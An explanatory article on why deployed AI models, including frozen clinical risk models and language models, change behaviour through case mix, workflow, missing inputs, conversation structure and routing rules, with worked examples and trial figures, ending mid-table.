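# How deployed AI models change behaviour through workflow, escalation and operator adaptation

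## Why an unchanged model can behave differently in use

Post-deployment drift is a lasting change in an AI model's behaviour or performance after an organisation has put it to use. Retraining can cause drift by altering the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output for a given input. Drift also happens in frozen models, whose parameters do not change. Frozen models are common, particularly in medicine. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) described healthcare as still relying mostly on static models.

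Developers usually test a model before release on cases they have set aside, but the accuracy they report may not hold a year later. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the parameters, input definitions or decision thresholds during that time, yet all four systems moved away from their validation results.

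A model is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, while a deployed system also includes the software, data feeds, rules and people through which an organisation uses the model. In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) compare a model to a drug, whose effect depends on the dose, the schedule and the patients who take it. They call the whole arrangement an "intervention ensemble", with the model as one element.

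### One case, from arrival to record

McCradden and colleagues use the example of IDx-DR, a program that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Its developers describe it as a locked algorithm, so any change in its results must come from something other than the algorithm.

When an adult with diabetes visits a primary care clinic, the clinic first decides whether the model should be used. The US regulator's indication covers only adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. Deciding which model, person or queue receives a case before anyone handles it is called task routing. A technician then photographs the retina. In the trial behind the product's approval, technicians had four hours of training and used a standard camera, and some patients needed more than one attempt to get a good enough image.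 The model's input is that photograph, including any blur or glare.

The model returns either a positive result, with advice to refer the patient to an ophthalmologist, or a negative result, with advice to screen again in 12 months. The clinician may or may not act on the result. If the patient sees the ophthalmologist, the specialist's finding goes into the record and can serve as an outcome label. An outcome label is a later record of what turned out to be true, and evaluators score the prediction against it. A patient with a negative result may have no such label for a long time.

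Other systems involve more people. One of Kopanitsa's four systems estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs, laboratory values and treatment orders. It raises an alert in the emergency department or on the ward, staff acknowledge or override the alert, and the software logs their choice. The diagnosis used as the label typically follows 3 to 14 days later. The system's operators are the people who enter the inputs, set the permissions and review the outputs. An escalation is when the model begins to handle a case and then hands it to a person or another authority.

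### Behaviour as an average over cases

What an organisation observes is the model's response to each input, averaged over the inputs that happen to arrive. Write *f(x)* for the model's response to input *x*: 1 if it flags the case and 0 if it doesn't or, for a model with some randomness, the probability that it flags. Write *Pₜ(x)* for the share of cases at time *t* that have input *x*. The observed flag rate is then

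*Bₜ = Σₓ Pₜ(x) · f(x)*

Fixed parameters and settings hold *f* constant. Nothing holds *Pₜ* constant.

Take a frozen model that flags 5% of routine cases and 40% of complex ones. At first nine cases in ten are routine. Later the mix becomes 70/30, perhaps because another tool has taken over some of the easy work. Per 1,000 cases:

| Routine / complex cases | Routine flagged | Complex flagged | All flagged |
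|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 45 | 40 | 85 (8.5%) |
| 700 / 300 | 35 | 120 | 155 (15.5%) |

The flag rate has nearly doubled, although the model treats every individual case exactly as before. The rise of 7 percentage points is the shift in the mix of cases (20 points) multiplied by the gap between the two groups' flag rates (35 points). If the model flagged both groups equally often, a change in the mix would not affect the total. Counting the groups separately confirms that their flag rates are still 5% and 40%. The reviewers' work has changed considerably, since complex cases now make up 77% of the cases they review, up from 47%.

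At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the VSAIL model estimates a patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. The hospital tracks how many flagged patients staff would have to screen to find one true case. Davis and colleagues report a monthly median of 19 during the first year. In February 2021 the figure jumped to 136, after the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients. Within the original group the median was still about 22, so the change in the overall figure could have been mistaken for a fault in the model.

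The input *x* is whatever reaches the model, so it can also change while the cases stay the same. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) cites a breast-screening system in which a software update to the mammography equipment changed how the images looked. The system then recalled women for further tests at three times the previous rate, although the AI model had not changed.

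### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians classify these shifts by which part of the data has changed. Let *X* be the inputs and *Y* the outcome the model is meant to predict.

Covariate shift is a change in *P(X)*, the distribution of the inputs. Concept drift is a change in *P(Y|X)*, the probability of the outcome given the inputs. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with an invented web shop whose model uses age and recent page visits to predict which customers will leave. In one scenario, the shop runs a campaign aimed at young people, and its average customer gets younger. This is covariate shift, and the model's rule remains valid. In the other, a competitor runs the campaign, and the shop's young customers visit fewer pages and start to leave. This is concept drift, because the model's rule no longer separates those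 who stay from those who leave. Both events change the inputs, so the shop cannot tell them apart by monitoring inputs alone until it learns which customers left.

Prevalence shift is a change in *P(Y)*, the share of cases that have the outcome. For example, in the IDx-DR trial, 24% of patients had the disease, and the program caught 87% of them and cleared 90% of the patients without it. Out of 1,000 such patients, it would flag about 209 correctly and 76 wrongly, so 73% of its positive results would be right. If both rates held in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, it would flag 87 out of 1,000 correctly and 90 wrongly, so only 49% of its positive results would be right.

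Several conditions usually change at once when a model is deployed. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that the model's F1 score fell from 0.831 in the training setting to 0.653 at a hospital. F1 combines the share of abnormal images found with the share of flags that are right. Abnormal images made up 48.4% of the training data and 27.9% of the hospital's test cases. That difference alone would lower F1, but the scanners also differed, and the hospital's radiologists had clinical information that the model lacked. We can't tell from these figures how much each factor contributed.

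Researchers also define "covariate shift" differently. Most earlier work uses the term only when *P(Y|X)* stays fixed, while *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping that condition, on the grounds that an unmeasured factor can change the inputs and their link to the outcome together. The stricter definition is more helpful for separating causes because it makes clear that the formula for *Bₜ* does not include the outcome *Y*. Under pure concept drift, a frozen model therefore keeps producing the same outputs at the same rate, and only their correctness changes.

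### Calibration and discrimination

Correctness has two parts, discrimination and calibration, and a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Discrimination is how well the model ranks higher-risk cases above lower-risk ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 200 patients a 10% risk, about 20 of them should have the outcome.

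Suppose a model starts to report double the true risk for everyone. The order of the patients is the same, so AUROC doesn't move. But a hospital that acts at 20% will now treat a patient whose true risk is 12%. In Kopanitsa's data, a system that predicts transfer to intensive care had an AUROC of 0.82 at validation and 0.81 in its first six months of use. Its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 over the same interval. (The ideal slope is 1; below that, high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low.)

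In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) argues that a change in case mix affects either discrimination or calibration, depending on the direction of cause and effect. A prognosis predicts an effect from its causes, for example a later heart attack from age and cholesterol. A different mix of patients then changes *P(X)*, the distribution of features, but not the risk for a patient with given features. Calibration depends on that risk, so it stays the same while discrimination changes. A diagnosis infers a disease from the symptoms it causes. In that case a different mix changes *P(Y)*, the prevalence of the disease, but not the symptoms typical of sick and healthy patients, so discrimination stays the same while calibration changes.

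The result holds for prognostic models only if they were well calibrated to begin with, and neither ranking nor calibration is sure to stay stable when a third factor drives both the features and the outcome. The empirical support is also lopsided, since only 16 of the 1,170 cardiovascular validation studies van Amsterdam used to test it concerned diagnostic models. Still, the result helps interpret what happened to Kopanitsa's intensive-care system. That system makes a prognosis and started out well calibrated, so a new mix of patients should have disturbed its ranking and left its calibration intact. Instead, its calibration worsened and its ranking held. A change in case mix alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, which fits Kopanitsa's finding that late and missing inputs tracked the decline more closely than patient characteristics did.

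### When drift does no harm

Drift can be neutral or welcome. In the 90/10 example, the extra flags may be right if complex cases are the ones that need attention. Rotalinti and colleagues note that a model can keep ranking patients correctly, and stay calibrated well enough to need no refitting, while the number of people above the treatment threshold rises or falls. The clinic then has a staffing problem even though the model still works. Van Amsterdam points out that discrimination can even improve in a new setting when fewer patients have a risk near 50%, where outcomes are most uncertain.

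The same measurement can sometimes have either a good or a bad explanation. Davis and colleagues saw signs that, for a model that predicts hospital readmissions, the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions was falling in the last year of their data. It is not possible to tell from the ratio alone whether the hospital had got better at keeping patients well after discharge or the model had begun to overstate the risk.

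### Changes that resemble drift in a frozen model

An organisation that retrains or replaces its model changes *f* itself and knows when it did so. A supplier's silent change is harder to detect, because the organisation requests a model by name over the internet and the supplier controls what runs under that name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models to decide on investments in start-ups while varying only the founder's name and university. One OpenAI model, requested under the same dated identifier and with byte-identical prompts, gave a different overall pattern of bias in September 2026 than in September 2025. For example, the advantage for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Because the inputs were identical, a shift in case mix cannot explain the difference. The nine effects differed jointly, but no single one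 passed the strictest test, and Facchini could not determine whether the supplier had swapped the model or only altered how it ran. Ruling out a version change requires fixed test inputs and a record of which version produced each output.

Generative models also vary from run to run, since they usually draw each answer at random from a range of likely ones. Another OpenAI model in Facchini's study showed an elite-university advantage of 0.34, and half that five weeks later. But the figure had varied between 0.27 and 0.42 within the first run, and Facchini interprets the later drop as instability. The definition of drift includes the word "lasting" to exclude changes like this.

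Changes to the software around a model can also alter how it behaves. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning before an answer, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, and added a standing instruction that capped the length of replies. Anthropic says the API, which gives developers direct access to the models, was unaffected. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback.

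*Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) distinguishes a change in the mix of prompts, which a frozen model can face, from a change in how well the model handles a given prompt, which comes from a deployment update. The Claude Code episode shows that such an update need not change the model's parameters. A user could type the same request in February and April and get a worse answer in April, because reasoning had been deleted from the part of the input that the user never saw, and an instruction had been added to it.

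### Where the path of a case can change

Even when a model's parameters are fixed, how a case is handled can change at several points. Changes in work processes alter the model's inputs, as when a laboratory result arrives late or a form no longer includes a field. New routing rules send it different cases. Escalation rules determine when a person takes over, and therefore which decisions and records result. As operators gain experience, they enter different information, check outputs more or less closely, and let the system do more or less unsupervised. When people act on a prediction, they can also change the outcome it predicted and therefore later data, an effect researchers call performativity.

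## How workflow changes what the model receives

A hospital risk model takes its inputs from fields in the patient record, such as the latest heart rate, the latest laboratory values and a nurse's answers on an admission form. Staff and machines fill in these fields in the course of other work. When a prediction is due, the software around the model collects whatever the fields contain. If the hospital changes how, when or in what form it produces this data, the model can drift even though the patients are the same. Researchers call this workflow-induced drift.

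### Late, blank and redefined fields

A model that predicts sepsis might use blood lactate, which rises in severe infections. When a patient arrives, a doctor orders the test, a nurse draws the blood, the laboratory analyses it, and the laboratory's computer sends the result to the patient record. If this takes 40 minutes and the model runs one hour after the patient arrives, the result is there in time. If the laboratory moves to another building and the process takes 80 minutes, the lactate field is still empty when the model runs.

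The software has to put something in the gap, often a typical value from the training data. Here is an invented model that calculates the risk *p* from the lactate level *L*:

*p = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 0.7L))*

For a patient with a lactate of 4.0, the model returns a risk of 23%. If that result is missing and a typical value of 1.5 is used instead, the model returns 5%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 20%, staff get no alert until the model runs again with the real value. A real model has many other inputs, which would reduce the error, but its developers set the weights on those inputs assuming lactate would also be available.

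Some software instead carries forward the patient's previous result, which is real but may be hours or days old. Kopanitsa lists stale, missing and late inputs as separate indicators.

Changes to forms and templates cause different problems. If a hospital removes a question from its admission form, the field is blank for every new patient from that day. If it adds a template with "no" already ticked, the field is never blank, but it contains "no" for patients whom nobody asked, so the quality of the input gets worse even though less data is missing.

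A field can also keep its name while its meaning changes. "First temperature" may be taken by the nurse at the entrance until the hospital reorganises its emergency department, and afterwards on the ward, where some patients have already had medicine for their fever. A new connection between two computer systems may deliver blood glucose in different units, or turn "result pending" into a zero. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, note that race-adjusted equations for lung function, which are not AI, have altered treatment recommendations. Laboratories report lung function relative to the value such an equation predicts, so a change of equation changes the reported result even when the patient's lungs have not changed, and a model that uses that result would produce a different output.

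### When missing data carries information

Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they suspect that a patient is seriously ill, so the existence of a result is a sign of risk before anyone reads the value. Statisticians call this informative missingness. A model can learn this pattern from its training data if its developers included an input for whether the test was done, or if the software marks empty fields with a special code.

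The pattern depends on test-ordering habits. In the invented figures below, doctors at first test only the patients they are worried about. Then the hospital adds the test to its standard admission orders. In both periods, 76 out of 1,000 patients have sepsis.

| Ordering habit | Patients tested | Sepsis among tested | Patients not tested | Sepsis among not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on suspicion | 200 | 60 (30%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
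| Test on admission | 900 | 74 (8%) | 100 | 2 (2%) |

A model that had learned only that tested patients have a 30% risk would now predict 270 cases among the 900 tested patients, but only 74 of those patients have sepsis. This is concept drift, because "tested" no longer means "a doctor was worried". Age, sex and the amount of disease in the hospital have not changed.

If the laboratory connection fails overnight, the sickest patients appear untested, and the model treats the missing results as a sign of lower risk. Kopanitsa, citing earlier work, notes that changes in test ordering and documentation can affect predictions of deterioration even when the mix of patients is fairly stable.

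### Four hospital systems over 18 to 24 months

Kopanitsa set out to measure how much such changes matter in routine use. The retrospective study covers the four unchanged systems mentioned earlier:

- System A estimates the risk that a ward patient will need intensive care within 24 hours (1.24 million predictions).
- System B is the sepsis alert (410,000 predictions).
- System C supports diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics, mainly from laboratory data (96,000 predictions).
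- System D uses measurements from CT and MR images to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days (68,000 predictions).

The study recorded the inputs as they stood at the time of each prediction. A dataset assembled later from the same patient records would include the laboratory results that arrived too late for the model, hiding the fact that the model had made its predictions without them.

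For each system, Kopanitsa compared the validation data with the first six months of use and with everything after that.

| System | AUROC: validation | First 6 months | Later | Calibration slope: validation | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
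| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In System A, the intensive-care system, calibration worsened before ranking did. Its calibration intercept, which should be near 0, fell from 0.02 to −0.18 and then to −0.36. If the later slope and intercept describe a single fitted line, a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to a true risk of about 41%, and a predicted 5% to about 8%. Calibration does not always deteriorate most, since the imaging system, D, had the best-preserved slope but the largest loss of AUROC.

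Inputs went missing more often over time, and not at random. In Systems A and B, the losses were greatest for recent vital signs, laboratory values still pending when the model ran, and form fields that staff complete as part of another task. In Systems C and D, the increases were smaller and involved late laboratory results and incomplete extraction of measurements from images.

To see what went along with the loss of calibration, Kopanitsa divided the period into intervals and ran regressions with the calibration slope as the main outcome. The pooled version has this form:

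*Performanceₛₜ = β₀ + β₁·Timeₛₜ + β₂·Populationₛₜ + β₃·Workflowₛₜ + uₛ + εₛₜ*

Here *s* is the system, *t* is the interval, *uₛ* is that system's baseline, and *εₛₜ* is the variation the other terms don't explain. The population indicators include demographics such as age, and the share of patients with the outcome. The workflow indicators include missing inputs, late inputs and changes in which inputs were available. The coefficients below come from separate regressions for each system. They are standardised so their sizes can be compared, and a negative coefficient means that the slope tended to be lower when the indicator was higher.

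| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late inputs | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08* | −0.23 |
| Change in available inputs | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Share of patients with the outcome | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07* | −0.08* |
| Demographics | −0.05* | −0.04* | −0.03* | −0.06* |
| Alerts acknowledged or overridden | −0.07* | −0.06* | no data | no data |

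\* The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

For System A, the coefficient for missing inputs is about eight times the one for demographics. Population change was still relevant, since the share of patients with the outcome had a modest association in both A and B. The rate at which staff acknowledged or overrode alerts showed no clear association in either system that logged it. This is not very surprising, because staff respond to an alert after the model has received its inputs.

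The pattern held when Kopanitsa varied the analysis. When he left out any one system, the workflow indicators still accounted for an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, against 5% to 7% for the population indicators. Missing and late inputs kept their negative association in all 12 alternative versions of the regression, while demographics had the expected association in only six. Changes in missing and late inputs also tended to come before the loss of performance, so they might serve as an early warning.

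These results show only an association, and Kopanitsa does not claim more. Two quantities that both move steadily in one direction will correlate whether or not one causes the other, and the time term in the pooled model only partly guards against this. The regressions also have fewer observations than the 1.8 million predictions suggest. If they used monthly intervals, as the main charts do, each system contributes at most 24 data points.

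The study covers one organisation, so the sizes of the effects may differ in others. Because Kopanitsa anonymised the systems and withheld details of local workflows, readers can't trace a rise in missing inputs to a particular form or laboratory. The predictions may also have influenced treatment, and therefore the outcomes used to score them.

### Image quality in Thai eye clinics

An input can also go wrong before it enters any database. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied a Google model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They observed and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics in Thailand. The study is old but is still a clear example of how working conditions affect a model's input.

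Before the model was introduced, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes, made an initial assessment and sent the images to an ophthalmologist. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to assess the images. With the model, the nurse could get a result while the patient was still there if the photograph was good enough.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes visits to the clinics over eight months. Room conditions were often an obstacle. Lighting differed from clinic to clinic, and some photographs were blurred or had dark areas. The model returned "ungradable" for some of these images because the flaws might hide signs of disease. Clinicians sometimes disagreed with this result, since an experienced person may be able to judge an image that the software rejects, and the disagreements caused frustration.

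The original study protocol automatically referred every patient with an ungradable image to an ophthalmologist. People with healthy eyes could therefore make an unnecessary trip and miss a day's work because their images were taken in a badly lit room. The researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists first reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records.

Earlier tests could not have revealed the extent of this problem. For example, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared a model with human graders on 25,326 gradable images from the Thai national screening programme. Accuracy on gradable images can be identical in two clinics even if one has 5% of its images rejected and the other 25%. The programme's equipment also varied. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven camera models with resolutions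 from 2 to 18 megapixels.

A later trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, did include rejected images. It covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020 and reported 94.7% accuracy for disease that threatens sight. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, but this figure combines those with eye disease, those with poor vision and those with ungradable images, so it does not show how many referrals came from image quality alone. The field study did not vary the lighting in a controlled way, so it showed how poor conditions led to rejections but not what share of rejections they caused.

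### What a language model receives

A language model receives one long sequence of text, and the user may have written only a small part of it. The deploying organisation's software assembles the rest. It typically starts with a template of standing instructions, then adds documents retrieved by a search, notes saved from earlier sessions (often called memory) and the conversation so far. The user's latest message comes last.

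Any of these parts can change while the message stays the same. A company might shorten its template, replace an old policy document or let the search return three documents instead of ten. Anthropic made this kind of change when it added an instruction to Claude Code to limit the length of replies. The software can also change what the model receives by attaching a note from memory that the user prefers short answers, even when the request needs a long one.

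The organisation decides whether the model gets a task all at once or in pieces. This decision is separate from any wording that operators choose themselves, and more basic.

### A task split over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a model gets the same information gradually instead of all at once. They took 600 instructions from existing tests in six areas: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, describing tables and summarising documents. They split each instruction into pieces. One arithmetic problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready, then gives the numbers one message at a time.

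Each model received the tasks in three forms: the original instruction, the instruction split into pieces and listed in a single message, and the same pieces given one per turn. In the one-per-turn form, another language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The list is a control. If a model does well on the list but badly in conversation, wording lost or altered in the splitting cannot be the main reason.

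The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each task, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The models kept 95% of their full-instruction performance when they received the instruction as a list, but performance fell by 39% on average when they received it one piece per turn. On database queries, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 out of 100 with the full instruction, 86.5 with the list and 46.0 in conversation.

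Laban and colleagues also separated a model's best results from its consistency. For each task, they defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of scores over the ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, aptitude dropped by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could still complete many of the tasks in a good run, but their scores varied much more between runs. Setting the randomness of the output to its minimum still left an unreliability of around 30 points.

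The transcripts suggest this happened because models often gave a full answer before they had all the details, filling the gaps with assumptions. That answer became part of the input for the next turn, and later replies built on it even when new details contradicted it. Two models that produce extra reasoning before they answer did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

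The simulated user revealed exactly one fact per message, which real users rarely do. But in a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, two models became much less reliable even when the researchers split each instruction into just two parts. The simulated user also made the task easier than real life by always supplying all the information in the end and never changing the subject, so Laban and colleagues think that losses in practice are probably larger.

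These results compare two ways of delivering a task and do not follow a system over time. They are relevant to drift when an organisation permanently changes how it delivers tasks to the model. For example, a company might switch to a chat window from a web form that collected all the details before the model ran. Many of its cases would then arrive in pieces, and a frozen model might start to do worse on the same work.

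### Tests on newer models

Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss shrank from 39% to 33% in a retest by Laban's team. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same method with five models. Scores fell in conversation by 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for the older GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the best scores on complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so an organisation that picks a model by its single-message scores may not get the one that performs best in conversation. *TurnWise* (2026) likewise found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than its single-turn answers suggested.

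Models' scores show a similar decline on patients' real questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question of a conversation to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Part of the decline may occur because follow-up questions can be harder to answer than opening ones.

Not every model does worse in conversation than on the original tasks. *SCB* (2026) tested models that take speech as input and reply in speech. GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% on the original tasks and 76.6% when it received them in pieces over a conversation. But it scored 81.6% when it received all the pieces at once, so the rewording had raised its score and the conversation had lowered it by 5 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview fell from 85.0% on the original tasks to 55.0% in conversation.

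### Retrieved documents and earlier replies

When the software also searches for documents, a conversation changes the search as well. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, examined this with 750 questions, ten models and 1.5 million simulated conversations. At turn *t*, the model's answer depends on the conversation so far, *Hₜ*, and on the retrieved documents, *rₜ*:

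*aₜ = LLM(Hₜ, rₜ), where rₜ = R(xₜ)*

*R* is the search method and *xₜ* is the search query. The software's designer has to choose what goes into *xₜ*, which can be the user's latest message alone or all of the user's messages joined together. One simulated message says that something "was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire", a cartoon character. A search on that message alone leaves out the user's original question.

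Averaged over seven search methods, answer quality fell by 11.7% when the query contained all the messages and by 16.3% when it contained only the latest one. BM25, which matches keywords, did better with only the latest message, losing 3.6 points instead of 6.5. HippoRAG2, which searches a network of linked facts, gave the best answers to complete questions but lost the most in conversation. Changing which messages the query contains can therefore improve or worsen a frozen model's answers, depending on which search method the organisation uses.

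Handa and Azad found that conversational wording made the search return worse documents in some systems. In others, the search returned the right evidence over the course of the conversation, but the model failed to combine it into a correct answer.

The model's own replies also become part of its later input. To measure their effect, Li and colleagues took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. The shorter input might have helped by itself, but in a subset of 264 conversations the gain was the same when the filler was as long as the original replies.

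A small average gain hid large effects in both directions. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The edit probably did not cause all of these reversals, because the models' results varied between identical runs even at the lowest randomness setting. Random variation is a less likely explanation for the differences between types of task. Removing the earlier replies raised scores by 22 points for calls to software tools and lowered them by 13 points for code, where an earlier draft may contain work worth keeping.

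Software can also repeat the user's earlier details in each new message. For GPT-4o, Laban and colleagues found that this raised the average score in conversation from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 for complete instructions. Restating everything once at the end worked better, at 76.6, but an organisation can't usually know which message will be the last. Handa and Azad found that repetition nearly eliminated the loss for some search methods but not others. Retraining can achieve more, though it changes the model's parameters rather than only its input. *Found in Conversation* (2026) used it to raise the accuracy of the small model Llama-3.1-8B in conversation from 44.7% to 71.7%.

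## How task routing changes which cases the model handles

An organisation can leave both the model and its data feeds alone and still change what the model does, by sending it different cases. Let *P(x)* be the mix of cases that arrive at the organisation, and *r(x)* the share of cases with input *x* that its routing rule sends to the model. The mix that reaches the model is then

*Q(x) = P(x) · r(x) / Σₓ P(x) · r(x)*

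A hospital may treat the same kinds of patients for years, yet *Q* will change on the day someone edits the rule.

### Fixed rules

The simplest routing rule depends on one or two facts about a case, such as those a clinic checks before using IDx-DR. Vanderbilt changed such a rule when it extended its suicide-risk model to more patients.

A fixed rule can also ignore the content of the case. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes such a rule in ChatGPT, where a smaller "mini" model handled a user's remaining requests once they reached a usage limit. The mini models therefore received both easy and hard requests from heavy users, and someone halfway through a long task could start getting worse answers.

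### Fewer sick patients, similar numbers of false alarms

A routing rule that depends on something related to the outcome changes how common that outcome is among the cases that reach the model. Suppose a clinic's model flags 90% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of people without it (its specificity). If 100 out of 1,000 people have the disease, the model flags 90 of them and also 90 of the 900 healthy people, so half of its positive results are correct.

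The clinic then starts sending people with typical symptoms straight to a specialist. This rule picks out 100 people, of whom 82 have the disease. Among the 900 people left for the model, 18 have it, a prevalence of 2%. For a prevalence *π*, the share of positive results that are correct is

*sensitivity · π / (sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π))*

With a prevalence of 2%, this is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%.

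The staff who follow up positive results now see about 88 false alarms, almost as many as before, but only 16 real cases instead of 90. They might well conclude that the model has broken. Its negative results are now correct 99.8% of the time, up from 98.8%. The clinic as a whole may be doing better, because 82 sick people reach the specialist sooner.

### When the remaining cases are harder

The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, but they often change too. Sensitivity is an average over sick people, some of whom are easy to recognise. If a routing rule removes the easy ones, sensitivity falls. Epidemiologists call this the spectrum effect.

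To see how it works, divide the same 1,000 people into four invented groups:

| Group | People | Model is right about |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, with typical signs | 80 | 95% |
| Sick, with faint signs | 20 | 70% |
| Healthy | 800 | 95% |
| Healthy, but with a condition that looks similar | 100 | 50% |

These rates average to 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Suppose that of the 100 people the clinic sends to the specialist, 72 have typical signs, 10 have faint signs and 18 have the similar condition. A different clinic might instead have a nurse send home 500 clearly healthy people. The model's accuracy within each group is the same in every row below.

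| Routing rule | People left | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Likely sick go to specialist | 900 | 2% | 81% | 91% | 15% |
| Clearly healthy go home | 500 | 20% | 90% | 84% | 58% |

Under the specialist rule, the model misses 19% of the sick people it handles instead of 10%, because most of them have faint signs. Under the nurse's rule, specificity falls because a larger share of the healthy people the model handles have the similar condition. Positive results still become more reliable, because the higher prevalence outweighs the lower specificity.

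Van Amsterdam's result about diagnostic models does not cover rules that select people by their symptoms, because such rules change both the prevalence of the disease and the typical symptoms of the sick and healthy people who remain.

### Risk scores and the MASAI trial

Software can route cases by calculating a risk score for each one and comparing it with a threshold. Researchers have studied this method extensively in breast screening, where many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues in which software ruled out low-risk mammograms before any radiologist saw them. With a low threshold, this cut the workload by 17% and excluded 1% of the exams that showed cancer. A higher threshold would save more work but exclude more cancers.

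The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a more cautious rule, under which a radiologist still read every exam. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national programme to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software gave each exam a risk score. Exams with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and those with a high score went to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University.

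*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the exams went to a single reader. That share largely determines how much work the rule saves. If a fraction *s* of exams gets a second reading, each exam takes 1 + *s* readings on average instead of 2, so the number of readings falls by (1 − *s*)/2. When *s* is 10%, the saving is 45%, close to the 44.2% the trial reported.

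An early analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). The difference in the full trial was statistically significant. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). False positives did not increase significantly.

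The latest analysis, by Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), covers interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This met the trial's standard of non-inferiority, meaning that the AI group did not do worse by more than a margin set in advance.

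| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
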